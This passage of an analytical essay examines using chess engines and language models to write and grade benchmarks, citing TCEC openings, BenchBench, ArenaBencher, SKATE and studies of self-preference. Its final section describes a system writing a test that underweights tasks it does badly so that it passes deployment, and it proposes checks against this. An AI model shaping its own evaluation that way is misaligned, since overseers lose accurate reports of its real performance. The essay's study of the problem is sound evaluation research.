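People still made the important choices. Pohl required both human players to be rated at least 2300 and both queens to be on the board, and he set the size of White's advantage. He also decided that a good test produces large rating gaps, and he raised Stockfish's lead to 108 points by rescoring the games so that none counted as a draw. Another forum member, Alayan, called this an accounting trick that doesn't reduce the number of games needed to tell two engines apart. The arithmetic supports Alayan,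 because if Black never wins, counting every draw as a win for Black doubles both the lead and its chance variation.

Jeroen Noomen, who picks the openings for TCEC finals, came to rely more on engines when his usual method failed. In *TCEC 27 superfinal book* (Noomen, 2024), he recalls that about half of his lines in the season 25 final led to evaluations much higher or lower than he had expected. He concluded that his own computer wasn't powerful enough to estimate them. A colleague has since run hundreds of candidate lines through Stockfish and Leela on faster hardware.

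*TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (Noomen, 2025) reports that Stockfish and Leela analysed each candidate opening for about 7 to 10 minutes for the season 28 final. The two engines were also the finalists, so they helped to prepare their own test, but Noomen made the final selection. He mostly chose positions with an evaluation of around 1.00, on the border between a draw and a win, and preferred those where the two engines expected different continuations.

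His aims came from people too. TCEC's organisers want fair and entertaining contests, and they believe a champion should play well in many kinds of opening, "not merely those that it favors". An engine's evaluation can show how close a position is to the line between a draw and a win, but not whether a champion should be good at playing it.

Using an engine's evaluations to define a test for engines is circular unless something outside the engine fixes what the numbers mean. Kaufman (2022), in *The trouble with UHO*, explains that an evaluation of 0.70 was very close to the border between a draw and a win in older engines, but only a good opening edge in Stockfish 15. In Stockfish 15.1, after the developers redefined the scale, it meant a big advantage but not a winning one. When Pohl switched to a newer version of KomodoDragon, its evaluations were about 0.25 lower, so he lowered the limits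 of his sets to match. Actual games provide the outside check. If too many games are drawn, or White wins both games in too many pairs, the tester needs a different set, regardless of the evaluations.

But games can't reveal an engine's mistake about a position if the engine's selection keeps that position out of the test. Suppose an engine evaluates a certain kind of position as hopeless for Black when Black can hold a draw. Its selection would leave those positions out, so the mistake would rarely affect its test results.

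The choice of openings may also influence how engines develop. Kaufman finds that balanced and unbalanced openings usually favour the same engine, but suspects that some neural networks are better suited to one kind. A post in *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* quotes a statement that one measured rating difference depended considerably on the kind of opening, although experience with unbalanced openings was good overall. The post also estimates that at least 99% of engine games start from unbalanced openings. If so, other tests would do little to reveal that engines had adapted to unbalanced openings.

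### Writing questions at the right level

Pohl's engines only selected from moves that people had played. Language models can write a whole test, and *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scored them on how well they do it. The researchers first extracted lists of topics and terms from existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Six models then wrote new questions from these lists, with quotas for topic, format and difficulty. Two more models also wrote questions for computer science in English.

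A panel of ten to twelve models answered the questions. Programs marked most of the answers, and another language model marked the 22% that needed judgement. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed the checks for ambiguity, wrong answers and other faults. In the table, discrimination is the correlation between answering a question correctly and doing well on the rest of the test.

| Model that wrote the questions | Questions that failed the checks | Average discrimination |
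|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 |

The models wrote mostly usable questions, but many were too easy for the panel. In English computer science, the panel's average score was between 85% and 91%, depending on which model wrote the questions. A question that systems answer correctly 88% of the time gives only about two-fifths as much information as one whose difficulty matches their ability. The scores were high partly because the quotas required easy questions as well as hard ones.

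Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.37 between how well a model answers questions and how well it writes them, and concluded that designing tests is a separate skill. They may be right, but at most eight models took both roles, and with eight models, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero more than a third of the time. They also reported a correlation of −0.62 between a model's share of faulty questions and its average discrimination. This result depends mainly on GPT-5 mini, since the correlation among the other five models in the table is only −0.15.

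Two people independently reviewed 146 of the questions. Between them, they found fatal flaws in five (3.4%), but they agreed on only one of the five. The low rate is encouraging, though the disagreement shows that even a serious flaw can be hard to recognise.

A model can also rewrite an existing test to make it harder. In *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote questions from GSM8K, a school maths test, and from a test of common-sense reasoning. It produced five versions of each question and checked the answers itself. Three models from a pool of six small ones then tried each version, and the versions they found hardest became examples for the next round. After three rounds, the best score had fallen from 90.1% to 58.6% in maths and from 68.6% to 53.0% in common sense.

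With the default settings, the harder tests spread the models out less overall, although the paper's abstract says the method improves separation. The average distance between a model's score and the mean fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points in maths and from 8.5 to 7.2 in common sense. However, the gap between the two best models in maths grew from 2.3 to 6.5 points, and that gap matters more than the overall spread when a test is close to saturation.

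The ranking also changed further down. Mistral-7B rose from fifth to third in maths because it lost only 12.8 points, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 47.7. It is unclear from the scores whether Llama had memorised more of the original questions or the rewriting happened to target its weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues also judged the new tests by two conflicting criteria. They call a test fair if all models fail about equally often, and separable if the models' accuracies differ. When answers are either right or wrong, the fairness and separability scores always add up to 100%, so rewriting a test can't improve both. Someone has to decide which matters more, and for a test meant to rank models, it should be separability.

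Expert reviewers judged 96 of 100 rewritten maths questions to be correct. In one published failure, the new version omitted a time limit needed to solve the problem. GPT-4o's own check missed the omission, which is a reason not to use the same model to write and check questions.

### When checking is easier than solving

Factoring is a problem whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. For suitably chosen numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

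Checking a summary of a book may be nearly as much work as writing it, because the summary doesn't show what it left out. Huyen notes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that a gibberish summary is easy to reject, but you may need to read the book first to check a coherent one.

An answer is easy to check when it includes everything needed for a short test, as the two factors do. It is hard to check that nothing important is missing or that no better answer exists. To confirm that a chess move is the best one, for example, a checker has to rule out every alternative.

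Another model can read the book and grade the summary, but the score then depends on that model. Huyen points out that if an application's score rises from 90% to 92%, the application may have improved, or someone may have changed the judge's instructions. A grade from an AI judge, like a chess evaluation, is hard to interpret without knowing exactly which version produced it.

In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) avoided judges by having language models write short computer programs for one another and predict the programs' output. Running a program gives the correct answer. In each of 50 rounds, each of six models tried to write a new program and nine wrong answers. All six models, including the writer, then repeatedly chose the program's output from four options, with different wrong answers each time. The instructions encouraged models to write questions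 that they could answer and their rivals could not. A rating system similar to Elo ranked the models by accuracy.

Weaker models wrote a useful test for stronger ones. Questions written by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small Claude models were enough to separate Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking hardly changed when the two stronger models also wrote questions.

This works because a model can write a program too complicated for it to follow, and running the program still gives the correct answer. If the weaker models had also marked the answers, the ranking would have depended on how independent their mistakes were, as it did when Guid and Bratko used a weak engine to grade champions.

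The method fails for any model that can run code, because such a model solves every question immediately. Some numbers are hard to factor even for someone who has a program that checks the answer, but predicting a program's output is hard only when the tester can run the program and the model can't. Gould and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using other kinds of checkable task.

### An exam for people

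12 Grams of Carbon's February 2026 blog essay *Measuring ASI* proposes that a system far more intelligent than people could prove it by setting them an exam. Experts must be unable to answer the questions even with existing tools, including other AI models, but people must be able to easily understand and verify the answers once they see them. The system must also have the correct answers.

Factoring shows that these conditions are too weak. Anyone with a laptop can multiply two huge primes, keep them secret and ask for the factors of the product. That exam would meet all three conditions, but its writer would know the answer only from having chosen the primes. To exclude such tricks, the essay's author later added a fourth condition, that the system must be able to solve its own exam without the answer key.

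In a trial of the idea on two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a problem whose answer was a particular 20-word sentence. Its words had to start with prescribed letters, its Scrabble value had to be 204, and the standard computer codes of its characters had to add up to 14,048. Many sentences might fit, so a solver would have to guess which one is in the answer key. The key is also wrong, because its sentence starts with a capital M, which makes the total 14,016. The total would be 14,048 only with a lowercase m.

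Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule. When it tried to state the rule, it found that the first word broke the rule, and it wrote that it could not reliably provide its own answer key. It also gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, as an example of a problem it could not solve.

A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The essay suggests an unproved conjecture as a good exam question. A system that finds such a proof by itself can meet all four conditions, because people had failed to answer the question but can verify the proof. The exam is therefore no longer purely hypothetical in mathematics.

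Passing the exam would still show less than the essay claims, because a system could be far better than people at mathematics but much weaker at other work. The exam is also limited to questions whose answers people can check. It gives only a pass or a fail, so it can't rank two systems that both pass unless they also take each other's exams.

### Whether the writer favours itself

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour themselves when they both write a test and mark it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages per language in Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every passage into English, and the model that wrote each passage scored its translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where 1 is best.

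| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test, so if one of them was the best translator overall, two of the three tests ranked the wrong model first.

Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means the model ranks itself too highly. The figures are −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT and −0.55 for Claude. The exact values are uncertain because the other two models' rankings serve as the reference and may be biased too.

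The models' self-preference came from both the passages they wrote and their marking. When an independent program scored the translations, the figures were −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude, so most of GPT's self-preference came from the passages it wrote and most of Claude's from its marking.

Xu and colleagues think that models have an advantage on passages they wrote because they fall back on their own habits in languages they handle poorly. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's passages were highly repetitive, and models translated their own repetitive passages better than other models did. But choosing the most varied passages instead of random ones helped only a little, changing Gemini's figure from −0.21 to −0.17.

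Using a language models know well helped more, though not in every case. In a separate test with open-ended requests in English, self-preference nearly disappeared for Gemini and Claude but stayed at about −0.2 for GPT.

Self-preference can also arise when a tester accepts a question only if the model that wrote it can answer it, which seems like a sensible quality check. Gould and colleagues simulated this by keeping only questions that the writer had answered correctly more than 55% of the time. Four of the six models then did better on their own questions than any other model did.

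The check alone can produce such a result, even if no model writes questions that suit its strengths. Keeping only the questions that a model fails has the opposite effect and biases a test against that model.

Models don't always do better on their own questions. In Zheng and colleagues' English computer science tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 79% of its own questions correctly and 88% of the questions by other models. The panel averaged about 86% on Claude's questions, so they were not much harder in general. GPT models had the largest advantage of any developer's models on their own questions, at 2.6 percentage points. A program could mark the answers to most of the questions, which removes one source of bias.

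Testers could have every system write an equal share of the questions. This cancels self-preference only if it is equally strong in all the systems. If two equally good systems each write half of a test, and one gains 10 points on its own questions while the other gains 2, the first finishes 4 points ahead overall.

### Who decides what to measure

In all these experiments, people decided what to measure. Zheng and colleagues chose the benchmarks that the models took their topics from. Liu and colleagues required each rewritten question to test the same ability as the original. Gould and colleagues defined a good question in their instructions. The experiments therefore provide evidence about writing and marking, but almost none about whether a model would choose worthwhile things to measure.

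There is a strong case for letting systems write and mark tests where something outside the system can expose a bad one. Noomen needed powerful engines to estimate how difficult his openings were, and people will need similar help in other fields where systems outperform them. If an engine selects an opening that always leads to a draw, the game results will show it. If a model writes a program that crashes, it can't be used as a test question. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof without assessing whether the theorem matters. People can then leave most of the writing and marking to machines and concentrate on choosing the tasks.

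The case against letting a system design the metric is strongest when the test determines whether that same system is deployed. The developer wants the system to pass, and training that rewards high scores may push the system toward writing a test it can pass, as Goodhart's law would predict. Either pressure could bias the test even if every question in it is correct.

Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of ordinary tasks but only 60% of tasks of one difficult kind, which make up a fifth of real work. Its overall success rate is 91.2%, so it should fail a test that requires 95%. If it writes a test in which the difficult kind makes up only 2% of the questions, it scores about 98% and passes, and a reviewer who checked every question and answer would find nothing wrong.

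The system may not know that these tasks are common, or that it does them badly, so it may not be trying to deceive anyone. Having other systems write the test is a partial remedy, but they may have the same weakness. KataGo, for example, played enormous numbers of games against itself without learning to handle the large rings of stones that opponents later used to beat it.

The people who will rely on the result can prevent the problem in the example by using records of real work to set the mix of tasks before the system writes any questions. They should also include questions from other sources and compare the scores. If a system does much better on its own questions than on equally hard ones from elsewhere, and its rivals show no such difference, the test probably favours it. The system's record in actual use can show whether passing the test predicted good work, if people can tell good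 work from bad.
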